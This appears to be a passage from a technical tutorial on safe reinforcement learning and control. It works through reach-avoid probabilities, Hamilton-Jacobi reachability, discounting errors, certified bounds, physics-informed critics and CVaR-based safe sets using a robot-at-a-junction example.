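The same recursion gives the lowest achievable probability of failing if the failure set replaces T and a minimum replaces the maximum. Abate and colleagues prove that this probability is always 1 minus the highest probability of staying safe, so a designer can use whichever form is more convenient.

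Reaching a target says nothing about what happens on the way. If a winch lifted fallen robots back to J, some of them would still get to G, and Reach would count those runs as successes. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the method to the reach-avoid problem, in which the robot has to reach the target before it enters the failure set. If W is the set of states that are in neither, the payoff is

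1_T(s₀) + 1_W(s₀) 1_T(s₁) + 1_W(s₀) 1_W(s₁) 1_T(s₂) + …

up to the last step. Each term is 1 only if the robot first enters T at that step and has avoided failure until then. At most one term can be 1, so the sum is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. Its average is the reach-avoid probability, and the recursion for the best policy is

Vₙ(s) = 1 if s is in the target set

Vₙ(s) = 0 if s is in the failure set

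Vₙ(s) = max over actions of E[Vₙ₋₁(s′)] for every other s, starting from V₀(s) = 0

### The junction, worked backwards

With no steps left, the robot has succeeded only if it is at G. With one step left, the probability of success from N is 0.95. From J, the probability is 0.2 by the road and 0 by the ledge, because on the ledge the robot would run out of time at N.

With two steps left, the ledge gives 0.95. Trying the road gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, because a robot that fails once can try only once more. With three steps left, the road becomes the better first choice. A robot that fails there still has two steps, which is enough to cross the ledge, so the road gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96.

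| Steps left at J | Ledge now | Road now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | road |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 | ledge |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | road |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.968 | road |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.992 | road |

With n ≥ 2 steps left, J is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8^(n − 2), which tends to 1 as n grows. The best action depends on the time left, so the robot must keep track of time as well as its position. With ten steps left, it tries the road up to eight times and takes the ledge only if all eight attempts fail. Overall, it falls in 0.8% of runs. A robot that never uses the ledge can't fall, but it reaches G within ten steps only 89% of the time. It needs 14 steps to reach G more often than a robot that goes straight to the ledge.

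This shows a weakness of the reach-avoid probability, which counts being late as exactly as bad as falling. With two steps left, the ledge has the higher reach-avoid probability, although a robot on the road would at worst be late. An owner who prefers a late robot to a broken one should extend the deadline or separately limit the probability of a fall.

### The same value from an ordinary reward

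The reach-avoid recursion solves an ordinary reward problem, although it looks unlike the usual Bellman equation. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, give the agent a reward of 1 when it first reaches the target and 0 at all other times. The run ends at the target or at failure, and there is no discounting. The return is then 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the probability of success from that state. At N, the usual Bellman equation gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

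The run must end after either a success or a fall. If it continued after a success, the robot could step out of the target and back in to collect a second reward. If it continued after a fall, the robot could be winched back up and still earn the reward of 1.

When there is a deadline, the time left has to be part of the state, much as the running total was for static CVaR. J with two steps left and J with three steps left are different states with different best actions. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, prove the equivalence for a version where the system stops moving once it enters either set and earns a reward of 1 at the deadline if it is in the target. They chose this form because standard reinforcement learning algorithms add up rewards and can't directly handle a product of indicators.

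More complicated goals fit the same scheme if the state also records how much of the task is done. For instance, if a robot has to collect a parcel before going to G, the state needs one extra bit for whether the robot has the parcel. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) shows that a wide class of goals about the order of events reduces to either reaching a set once or visiting it infinitely often. The paper treats the first problem fully but has only partial results for the second.

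### Why a penalty for failure is not enough

Engineers more often penalize the agent for failing and adjust the penalty until it behaves well. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) argue in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* that it is generally hard to get a clear trade-off between safety and cost this way without a systematic procedure.

One reason is that the resulting values don't show the probability of failure. N has a value of 7 under the original rewards, but it would also have a value of 7 if a fall were twice as likely and the penalty were 20 points instead of 50.

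The tolerance for failure that a penalty sets also depends on the other rewards. If the penalty for a fall is c points, a robot that maximises its average return takes the ledge whenever the probability of a fall is below 4/(10 + c). For a tolerance of 1%, the designer has to set c to 390. If someone later raises the reward for the road from 6 to 9, the same penalty gives a tolerance of 0.25%, so the robot avoids ledges it used to accept even though the safety requirement hasn't changed.

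Small changes can also spoil the reward of 1 for success. Chatterjee and colleagues work through several of them:

- A penalty for failure. This is harmless if every run ends in success or failure. With a penalty of γ, a policy that succeeds with probability P scores (1 + γ)P − γ, which is highest for the same policy as before. With a deadline, a run can also end because time is up, and the result no longer holds. With two steps left at J, any penalty above 11.8 makes the robot try the road twice and succeed only 36% of the time.
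- A charge for each step. With no deadline and a charge of 0.02 per step, the ledge scores 0.91 and the road 0.90, so the robot takes the ledge although the road always succeeds in the end. With a charge of 1 per step, the ledge scores −1.05. A robot that could jump off at J would do so, because ending the run after one step scores −1.
- A constant added to every reward. This makes no difference when all runs have the same length. When the agent can affect the length, an extra point per step pays it to stay out of both the target and the failure set for as long as possible.

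Discounting changes the meaning too, because a late success then counts for less than an early one.

### Choosing p and N

Most safety requirements take the form "succeed with probability at least p within N steps". The feasible set for such a requirement is

{ s : V_N(s) ≥ p }

or the same with Safe_N if the robot only has to avoid failure. N, the narrow point, is in the reach-avoid set for any p up to 0.95, and more time doesn't help it. J is in the set at p = 0.95 if the robot has at least two steps, at 0.99 if it has ten and at 0.999 if it has 20.

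A state is in this set if some policy meets the requirement from there, so the guarantee holds only while the robot follows such a policy. J with ten steps left is in the 0.99 set, but a robot that goes straight to the ledge from there succeeds with probability 0.95. Abate and colleagues therefore define a separate, usually smaller set for each policy.

The owner can work out p from the number of trips and the acceptable failure rate. If the robot makes 1,000 trips a year and the owner accepts one failure in ten years, p is 0.9999 per trip. At J, meeting this p takes 30 steps. If the schedule allows only 20, the owner has to accept more failures or find a better route.

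N should match the time available for the job or, for a system that runs continuously, the period during which people rely on it. A value of p means little without N. The probability of staying safe cannot rise as N grows. For example, a risk of 0.1% per step leaves a 90% chance of staying safe for 100 steps and a 37% chance for 1,000. The best reach-avoid probability never falls as N grows, because extra time gives the robot more options.

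There is no point in computing p more precisely than the model's probabilities are known. If the 5% chance of a fall was estimated from one fall in 20 trial crossings, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. At 25%, the ten-step value of J is 0.958 instead of 0.992. An owner who needs 0.9999 has to measure the chance of a fall from the ledge much more carefully first.

### No deadline

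With unlimited time, the values no longer depend on a clock, and the equation at J becomes

V(J) = max{ V(N), 0.2 + 0.8 V(J) }

The solution is V(J) = 1, which the robot achieves by always taking the road. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one fixed rule for choosing actions is optimal in problems of this kind.

If the agent can wait, the equation may have more than one solution. Suppose the robot can also stand still at N. The equation there is V(N) = max{V(N), 0.95}, and every number from 0.95 to 1 satisfies it. The correct value is the smallest, 0.95, which the backward calculation finds if it starts from 0.

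A robot that knows the correct values can still fail if it always picks an action that attains the maximum. Standing still at N keeps the value at 0.95, the same as going on, but a robot that stands still forever never reaches G. Chatterjee and colleagues call a policy "thrifty" if it never gives up any value and "equalizing" if the value still to be collected goes to zero as the run continues. An optimal policy has to be both, and standing still at N is thrifty but not equalizing.

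### When the robot can't see its state

The recursions assume that the robot always knows its state. Lesser and Oishi (2014) warn in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* that the calculation may overestimate safety if this assumption is false.

For example, suppose one day in twenty is icy, and the robot always falls if it crosses the ledge on an icy day but never falls on a dry one. The robot has two steps left. If it can see the ice, it takes the ledge on dry days and tries the road twice on icy ones, and succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.968. If it can't see the ice, its best policy is to take the ledge every day, which succeeds with probability 0.95.

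The usual remedy is to replace the state with a belief, the probability of each state given everything the robot has observed. For safety problems, the belief must also include the probability that the robot has stayed safe so far. For example, a robot might be equally likely to be in either of two places, but could have reached the second only by passing through the failure set. If it is in the second place, the run has already failed and its actions no longer matter. It should therefore choose the action that suits the first place, but a belief about its current position alone gives both places equal weight.

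Exact solutions quickly become impossible to compute. The calculation stores a list of vectors, each giving the value of one plan from every state. With two actions and two possible observations, the standard bound on the list's length grows from 2 to 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than 2 billion in five steps. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) instead computes the best vectors for a sample of beliefs and drops the rest. Leaving out plans can only lower the maximum, so the method understates the probability of safety and errs on the side of caution. The paper demonstrates the method on a simple temperature-control problem.

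### Linear programming

A designer can also find the values with a linear program, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. For the junction with three steps, the unknowns are Vₙ(J) and Vₙ(N) for n = 1, 2 and 3:

minimise the sum of all the unknowns, subject to

Vₙ(J) ≥ Vₙ₋₁(N) (ledge)

Vₙ(J) ≥ 0.2 + 0.8 Vₙ₋₁(J) (road)

Vₙ(N) ≥ 0.95 (go on)

with V₀(J) = V₀(N) = 0. The solution has V₃(J) = 0.96, as before.

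Minimising the values finds the highest probability of success. Each constraint requires a state's value to be at least as high as a particular action can achieve, so no permitted solution is lower than the true maximum. The true values also satisfy all the constraints, so they are the lowest solution. Schmid and Lygeros prove this for the probability of staying safe, and credit the reach-avoid version to earlier work by Kariotoglou and co-authors.

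Schmid and Lygeros acknowledge that the linear program is no faster than the recursion. It is more flexible, however. Schmid and colleagues use one to minimise a separate cost while keeping the probability of success above a chosen level. The designer can also replace a long table of values with a weighted sum of a few smooth functions and use the program to find the weights. But any solution that satisfies all the constraints is at or above the true probability, so such an approximation can overstate safety but not understate it. An engineer should therefore simulate the resulting policy and count its failures before relying on the figure.

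### The cost of a grid

The junction has four states, but a real robot's position and speed can take any value. The most common approach is to divide the state space into cells and treat every point in a cell as the same state. Abate, Katoen and colleagues do this for a system without control inputs. They replace the continuous system with a finite Markov chain, then compute the chain's probability of staying safe.

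Schmid and Lygeros compared a grid with smooth functions in a simulated room 50 metres square. A robot had to reach one corner without hitting the outer or interior walls. At each step it turned to a chosen heading, with a random error, and moved three metres. They estimated the grid's transition probabilities by simulating 1,000 moves for every combination of cell and heading. The smooth functions generally gave higher probabilities of success than the grid, most clearly along the edges of the room and between two of the walls.

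The grid was also faster. For 20 time steps, a grid of 100 by 100 cells took 90 seconds on a tablet computer, while 20 by 20 smooth functions took almost an hour and a half. This was mainly because the program calculated the grid's transition probabilities once and stored them, but drew new samples for the smooth functions at every step.

Storing the probabilities on a grid is feasible only when the state has very few dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 cells, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. Hoshino and Nakahira put the practical limit of grid methods at four or five dimensions, unless the problem has a special structure that a program can exploit. A standard drone model has 12 dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Even at ten points per dimension, its grid would have a trillion cells.

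## Learning reachability values from samples

A grid over a drone's 12-dimensional state space is too large to compute, and for many robots the transition probabilities are unknown. In both cases an engineer can run the robot or a simulator, record what happens and train a critic to estimate how safe each state is. The critic's backups resemble the recursions for a known model, but two of their common features introduce errors. Discounting makes distant failures and successes count for less, and averaging over random outcomes can let a wide safety margin in one outcome offset a failure in another.

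Many learned methods derive from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory that measures how close a system comes to failure instead of how likely it is to fail.

### The worst margin along a run

The technique starts from a margin function h, which measures how far each state is from failure. Here a positive margin means a violation, although many papers use the opposite sign. For a robot near the edge of a platform, h could be its position relative to the edge in metres. The robot is then three metres short of the edge at h = −3 and one metre past it at h = +1.

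A robot is moving toward an edge 3 metres away, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres to stop, so it stops 1 metre short of the edge. At 3 metres per second it needs 4.5 metres and goes over. The margin, measured as distance past the edge, is −3 at the start of both runs, so it doesn't show which starting state is safe. The Hamilton-Jacobi value is the worst margin over the whole run under the best available control. It is −1 for the slower robot and +1.5 for the faster one, where a positive value means that failure is unavoidable.

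Engineers usually add a disturbance, such as wind, and assume that it does as much harm as it can within a known limit. If the wind can push the slower robot towards the edge with 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and its value rises from −1 to +1. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the usual rule for this contest: the disturbance may respond to the control so far but cannot foresee it. In discrete time the value satisfies

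V(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of max over disturbances of V(s′) }

The worst margin from now on is the worse of the current margin and the worst future margin. This takes a worst-case view of uncertainty, which is usually too cautious.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit for solving such equations on a grid at six dimensions. Learned versions have handled up to 112 dimensions, in a task where the robot sensed its surroundings with lidar, a laser range finder. But five of the seven methods in the survey's main table that learn without a model assume that nothing is random, which matters once the robot is on the ledge.

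### Why training needs a discount

Without a discount, this equation can have more than one solution, as the reach-avoid equation can when the robot is able to wait. If the robot is parked in a safe place with a margin of −1, its value should be −1, but any number from −1 upwards satisfies V = max{−1, V}. A critic that starts at 5 therefore stays at 5, and the robot appears unsafe throughout training.

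Fisac and co-authors published the standard remedy in 2019, and Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use it to train their critics. With the sign changed to match the margins here, it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over actions of V(s′) }

The first term covers the case where the run ends now, which has probability 1 − γ, and the robot scores its current margin. For the parked robot with γ = 0.9, an initial guess of 5 becomes 4.4 after one backup, then 3.86, and approaches −1. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution and the values converge to it from any starting guess.

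Training then works much like Q-learning:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores the state, the action, the margin and the next state.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions and computes the right-hand side of the equation for each, using the critic's own estimate for the next state.
3. It moves the critic's output towards these targets.

If the actions are continuous, the algorithm can't compare them all to find the minimum, so it trains a second network, the actor, to propose the safest one.

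### Failures that are too far away

The discounted value is never higher than the true worst margin, so its errors always make the robot look safer than it is. Suppose a robot has a margin of −1 now, will fail in k steps whatever it does, and then stays at a margin of +1. Its discounted value is

V = 2γᵏ − 1

With γ = 0.9, this is positive for a failure up to six steps away and negative from seven steps on, so a robot certain to fail in seven steps counts as safe. With γ = 0.99, the same thing happens at 69 steps, or about seven seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. The sign is correct for every k only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

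El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, apply the discount differently. Their value shrinks future margins towards zero instead of mixing them with the current one. For a robot that has to avoid failure, with one backup per time step, their equation amounts to

V(s) = max{ h(s), γ min over actions of V(s′) }

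The doomed robot now scores γᵏ, which is positive for every k. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so the discount can't make an unsafe state look safe. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the equation has a single solution and that repeated backups converge to it. Earlier methods achieved either this convergence or the correct sign, but not both in one backup.

The equation was tested on a system with two state variables (position and speed) and on a three-variable system in which a car had to steer around a forbidden circle. In both, a small neural network closely matched the values from a conventional solver. In the car problem, the boundary between safe and unsafe states also matched the undiscounted boundary.

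This equation makes distant failures hard to detect. A robot that can stay safe forever scores 0, and with γ = 0.9 a robot that will fail in 30 steps scores 0.04. The exact values have the right signs, but a critic with typical errors of 0.05 could not distinguish them. The tests also used a known, deterministic model. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training converges with a neural network, since fitting a network between backups can undo the shrinking of errors.

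### How discounting distorts a probability

The reach-avoid probability has a similar problem. A common way to learn it is to keep the recursion for a known model, drop the deadline and add a discount:

V(s) = 1 in the target set, 0 in the failure set, and γ E[V(s′)] everywhere else

A run that reaches the target after T steps now counts as γᵀ instead of 1. The ledge takes two steps, so with γ = 0.9 it scores 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.770. The road satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8V), so it scores 0.643. An agent that maximises the discounted value therefore picks the ledge, where it can fall, even though the true probabilities of reaching the target are 0.95 for the ledge and 1 for the road.

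As with discounted returns, the road can have a lower value than the ledge because it takes longer. This happens for every γ between about 0.27 and 0.982. At γ = 0.99, the road has the higher value, 0.952 against 0.931 for the ledge.

Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the distortion but can slow learning. In the worst case, the error in the values takes seven backups to halve at γ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The right γ also depends on how long the safest route takes, which the designer may not know before training.

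A task with a deadline doesn't need a discount. Hoshino and Nakahira include the remaining time in the state, so every run ends after a known number of steps and they can set γ to 1 and learn the probability itself. However, this gives the critic an extra dimension to learn.

### A certified lower bound

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discount and relies on it to underestimate the probability of success. The paper defines a reach-avoid probability certificate as a function that never exceeds the policy's true probability of success. If the certificate is at least 0.9 in some state, the policy succeeds from there with probability at least 0.9.

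The discounted value above is a lower bound on the true probability, since each successful run counts for at most 1. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that it can certify any threshold below the true probability if γ is high enough. To certify 0.9 at the junction, γ must be at least 0.973 for the ledge and 0.978 for the road.

The difficulty is in the training. Outside the target, this equation has no immediate reward, so a critic that starts from zero learns nothing until the robot first happens to reach the goal. An agent that also has to keep its costs down may simply stay near its starting point. Pan and colleagues therefore propose a second equation:

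V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ E[V(s′)] } }

Here h is +1 in the failure set and −1 elsewhere, while g is −1 in the target set and positive elsewhere. (The paper allows any scale M in place of 1.) Lower values of V are better, and when V(s) is negative, the probability of success from s is guaranteed to be at least −V(s).

The new equation lets the critic learn from falls as well as successes. The designer can also vary g across the state space, for example with distance from the goal. Since V can't exceed g outside the failure set, states near the goal then get lower values than distant ones, even when the critic predicts that most runs will fail.

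At N with γ = 0.9, the equation gives 0.9 × (0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 1) = −0.81. One step earlier, at J, the value is −0.729 for the ledge and −0.643 for the road, so the certificate guarantees success probabilities of at least 0.729 and 0.643, respectively. Both bounds are correct, but neither is close to the true probability, and the ledge still looks better than the road.

The bound for the ledge is lower than the 0.770 from the simpler equation because a fall now counts as −1 instead of zero. Raising γ can't fully fix this, because the bound approaches only 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 as γ approaches 1. An owner who requires 0.92 could never use this certificate to approve the ledge, although the ledge meets the requirement. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but not necessary.

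The theorem's guarantee applies to the exact solution of the equation, but a neural network only approximates that solution. A trained critic therefore outputs an estimate of a lower bound, and this estimate can be too high.

### Undoing the discount

To recover usable probabilities, Pan and colleagues divide by a compensation factor, the average discount among successful runs:

φ(s) = E[γᵀ, given that the run succeeds]

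Every successful run on the ledge takes two steps, so φ = 0.81. On the road, φ = 0.643. Dividing the values from the simpler equation by these factors gives the true probabilities, 0.770/0.81 = 0.95 for the ledge and 0.643/0.643 = 1 for the road. Dividing the values from the second equation gives 0.90 for the ledge and 1 for the road, because the factor corrects for time but not for the extra weight on falls. Both sets of results correctly rank the road above the ledge.

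The corrected probability is no longer certified, because the algorithm also has to learn φ. It does this by recording how many steps each successful run had left from each state it visited. If it underestimates φ on the ledge as 0.70, the corrected probability is 1.10. The estimate of φ is least reliable where success is rare, because few runs from those states provide data. It also has to change whenever the policy changes. Pan and colleagues use the corrected value to guide training and do not present it as a guarantee.

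They tested the parts separately. On FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal safely, the compensation factor brought the simpler equation's estimates much closer to the true probabilities. They then trained agents on four simulated control tasks with each of the two equations, using the compensation factor and the same number of training iterations for both. The table gives the share of runs that reached the target safely.

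| Task | Simpler discounted equation | Second equation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Hopper (one-legged robot, noisy actions) | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Safety HalfCheetah (two-legged runner, noisy actions) | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| PointGoal (navigation, no noise) | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| FixedWing (aircraft, no noise) | 0.47 | 0.88 |

This is good evidence that the richer signal helps an agent learn from a fixed amount of training, though the simpler equation might catch up with more. It doesn't show that the second equation estimates probabilities more accurately, because the table measures the agents' performance, not their critics' predictions. On the ledge, the second equation's estimate is the less accurate of the two.

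### When averaging hides a fall

The second error appears when engineers apply the Hamilton-Jacobi backup to a system with random outcomes. The obvious adaptation replaces the next state's value with its average:

V(s) = max{ h(s), E[V(s′)] }

Suppose the margin is 0 now and will be +1 or −1 at the next step, with equal probability, after which the run ends. The average of the next values is 0, so the backup returns max{0, 0} = 0, which indicates no violation. But half of the runs violate the limit. The worst margin is +1 in those runs and 0 in the others, so its true average is 0.5. The maximum of an average is never more than the average of the maxima, so this error, too, always makes the robot look safer than it is.

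On the ledge, let the margin be −1 at the narrow point N, +1 after a fall and −5 at the goal. The average over the next states is 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 1 = −4.7, and the backup at N is max{−1, −4.7} = −1, so the 5% chance of falling has no effect on the value. Because the large safety margin at the goal outweighs the fall in the average, the value would become positive only if the probability of falling exceeded five in six, and adding a discount doesn't help.

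The averaged version accepts a ledge that gives way on four trips out of five. The worst-case version makes the opposite error and assigns N a value of +1 however rare the fall is.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by replacing the margin with an indicator that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. For a fixed policy, the probability of ever failing is then

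P(s) = max{ 1_F(s), E[P(s′)] }

They prove that this equation is exact. If the robot has already failed, the indicator is 1 and so is the maximum, which is correct whatever happens next. If it hasn't failed, the indicator is 0, and the maximum is the average of the next values because probabilities are never negative. The backup gives 0.5 in the coin-flip example and 0.05 at N.

Labels of −1 for safe and +1 for failed also avoid the conflict, but they change the value to 2P − 1, which is positive only when failure is more likely than not. At N the value is −0.9, so an engineer who treats every negative value as safe would approve the ledge. Tolerating a 1% chance of failure requires a threshold of −0.98.

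With indicators, the critic no longer distinguishes a near miss from a safe distance, or minor damage from severe damage, and it learns only from actual failures, which may be rare. If training needs a discount, the critic will also underestimate the probability it learns. With γ = 0.9, the discounted probability of falling from J by the ledge is 0.0405 instead of 0.05, so the route looks safer than it is. Underestimating the probability of success errs on the side of caution, so a designer who needs a conservative bound should learn that probability instead.

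### One value for reward and safety

Some researchers fold the margin into the value that the agent uses to earn reward. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train two critics together. One estimates a safety score S, which is the worst margin with its sign reversed, so that high scores are safe. The other estimates a joint value:

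Q = (1 − γ) min{ r, −h } + γ min{ r + E[Q′], S }

Here r is the reward and Q′ is the joint value at the next step, with the best action and the worst disturbance. The safety score caps the joint value, so if the robot is heading for a violation, an action's joint value can't rise far, however much reward the action would bring.

The designer multiplies the margin by a large constant K so that, in a safe state, the ceiling is high enough to leave the reward unaffected. If rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.99 and the smallest safety score among safe policies is 0.1, K must be at least 1,010 by the paper's formula. Rao and colleagues warn that such scaling can make training numerically unstable, and in practice they set K by trial and error.

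They prove that their algorithm converges to the best safe policy in problems small enough for a table. The proof assumes that the safety critic gives a clearly unsafe score to every action that could lead out of the safe set. But their safety equation takes the average inside the maximum (or inside the minimum, with their signs), so on the ledge the critic would score a 5% chance of a fall as safe, contrary to this assumption. Their adversary covers disturbances such as a push, but the equation still averages over ordinary randomness in the next state. The assumption is much more plausible in the simulated tasks they tested, where a neural version of the method had almost no safety violations.

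| Method | What the value represents | Effect of the discount | Effect of random outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted margin (2019) | worst margin | can hide distant failures | can hide unlikely failures |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | whether failure is avoidable, by its sign | keeps the sign, shrinks the size | not covered |
| Rao and colleagues | reward with a safety ceiling | can hide distant failures | can hide unlikely failures |
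| Ganai and colleagues | probability of failure | too low if discounted | exact |
| Pan and colleagues | lower bound on the probability of success | lowers the bound | falls lower the bound further |
| Hoshino and Nakahira | probability of success by a deadline | no discount needed | exact |

These entries describe exact solutions. The last three rows apply to a robot on a slippery ledge. The choice among them depends on whether the task has a deadline and whether the owner needs an estimate or a bound. The sign-preserving equation suits a system with an accurate, deterministic model.

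### Checking the critic against the laws of motion

Even with the right equation, a critic can be inaccurate in states the robot seldom visits. In continuous time, the reach-avoid probability satisfies a partial differential equation that relates its rate of change over time to its slope and curvature across the state space. If engineers know the laws of motion, they can check the critic against this equation at any state, even one the robot has never visited. A physics-informed network uses the size of the mismatch as a training loss.

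Training on the mismatch alone is unreliable. A value of zero everywhere satisfies the differential equation because all its derivatives are zero. It is wrong only at the edge of the target, where the value has to be 1. Hoshino and Nakahira demonstrated the problem with a particle that moves along a line under random noise and has two seconds to reach a target. The best policy is to head for the target at full speed, and an exact formula gives the probability of success.

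The experiment compared three methods, each trained ten times. Six of the ten runs that used only the differential equation ended with poor policies and nearly trivial values. Training error was no higher in these six runs than in the four successful ones, so it could not be used to identify the failures. TD3, a standard method that trains a policy and its critic from experience, found a good policy in all ten runs but estimated the probabilities less accurately. The combined method starts by learning from experience and gradually shifts the weight to the differential equation. It found near-optimal policies in all ten runs, and its values were as accurate as those from the four successful runs that used only the differential equation.

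In a harder test with eight dimensions, counting the time left, a simulated car had to enter a controlled drift without spinning out or leaving the road. Hoshino and Nakahira first trained the policy with TD3 for 5 million updates, then phased in the differential equation over another 10 million. A language-model coding agent reviewed the results after each stage and proposed the next weights. Raising the weights too fast damaged the policy.

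When the critic's predictions were compared with success rates in repeated simulations, the average squared error was 0.0586 for the combined method, against 0.0657 and 0.0636 for two versions of TD3. The gain came from states far from the car's usual paths, while TD3 was more accurate near those paths. An average squared error of 0.0586 means the predicted probability is typically off by about 0.24. That may be accurate enough to show which regions are recoverable, but it is far too coarse to establish that a state meets a required probability of 0.99.

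The paper also proves a bound on the critic's error in terms of the mismatch and the error at the boundary. The bound includes a problem-dependent constant and requires the mismatch to be small throughout the region, not only at the sampled points. A small training error therefore does not guarantee an accurate critic, as the six failed runs show.

### Cameras and latent states

So far the critic has received the state as a short list of numbers, such as position and speed. A robot that works from camera images doesn't have this list. Engineers can instead use a large pretrained network to condense the images into a latent state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and train the reachability critic on that.

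Tabbara and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm. Their encoder combined two camera views, the arm's position and a written constraint such as "avoid the milk box", so one critic could handle different constraints in the same scene. During training, the simulator calculated the margin from the exact distance between the arm and the forbidden objects. When the critic rated a planned action unsafe, the robot took a safer one. The researchers compared the shared critic with separate critics for each object, and camera input with exact object positions. The table shows how often the arm hit a forbidden object in 50 test scenes.

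| Critic | Input | Moving a block | Wiping a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% | 84% |
| One per object | exact positions | 48% | 18% |
| One per object | camera images | 56% | 58% |
| Shared, with written constraint | exact positions | 46% | 48% |
| Shared, with written constraint | camera images | 46% | 72% |

Every critic reduced collisions, but with most critics the robot still hit a forbidden object in about half of the scenes or more. With 50 scenes, differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance. Vision was not the only problem, because the learned values and the safer actions were unreliable even when the robot knew the exact position of every object.

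The shared critic responded to the wording of the constraint. When the researchers steered the arm towards one of two objects while it was moving a block, the arm touched the object named in the constraint 26% of the time and the unnamed one 74% of the time. With objects that were not in the critic's training data, collisions with the named object rose to 52%.

A latent state can also leave out something that safety depends on. A single image shows where an arm is but not how fast it is moving, and speed can affect whether a state is safe, as it did for the sliding robot at the platform's edge. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) adds the velocity of each part of the arm to the latent state, along with its distance and direction from objects in the scene. The researchers trained one critic on four two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth, repeating this with each of the five held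 out in turn. The critic reduced collisions on the held-out robot, and training on more robots improved the results.

Outside a simulator, someone also has to supply the margin. Distance works as the margin for a milk box, but not for a constraint such as "don't spill anything". The paper on the written-constraint critic tested how well eleven vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could label 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The best overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures. Two models labelled every image safe. A critic trained on such labels would treat the missed failures as safe states, and changing the discount or backup could not correct that.

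## Measuring how severe a violation could be

Suppose two policies each break a safety limit in 5% of runs, one by 1 unit and the other by 10, as when one robot scrapes a wall and another crashes into it. Their probability of failure is the same, but their CVaR differs. At α = 0.1, CVaR is the mean violation over the worst 10% of runs. Half of those runs are violations and half are safe runs, which count as 0, so the CVaR is 0.5 for the first policy and 5 for the second.

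Choosing the policy with the lower probability of violation can even mean choosing the more harmful one. If a third policy exceeds the limit by 10 in 1% of runs, it fails a fifth as often as the first, but its violation CVaR is 1, twice the first policy's.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses the worst margin of a run to measure the size of a violation, but it doesn't account for how likely the violation is. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) accounts for both by applying CVaR to that margin.

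### The risk-sensitive safe set

Let h be the margin function, positive for a violation, and let H be the highest value of h during a run of N steps. The risk-sensitive safe set is

S(α, r) = { s : min over policies of CVaR_α(H) ≤ r, starting from s }

A high margin is bad here, so CVaR is the average margin over the fraction α of runs with the highest margins. The tolerated severity r has the same units as the margin, such as feet of water. Lowering the tail level α or the severity r shrinks the set S(α, r), so every state in S(0.05, 1) is also in S(0.1, 1) and in S(0.05, 2).

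If the best policy from a state violates the limit by 10 in 5% of runs and scores 0 in the rest, the state's CVaR is 0.5/α for any α of at least 0.05. With r = 5, the state is in the set if α is at least 0.1, and with r = 1 only if α is at least 0.5. The probability-based safe set is the special case where α = 1 and h is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, which makes r the tolerated probability of failure.

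The designer also has to decide what h should be in safe states. If h is negative there, a CVaR of 0 or less guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most α. At the narrow point N, if h is −1 before a fall and +1 after it, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, so N is in S(0.1, 0). If h is instead +10 after a fall, the CVaR is 4.5 and N is no longer in the set, even though the robot falls just as often. If h is 0 in every safe state, r = 0 allows no violations.

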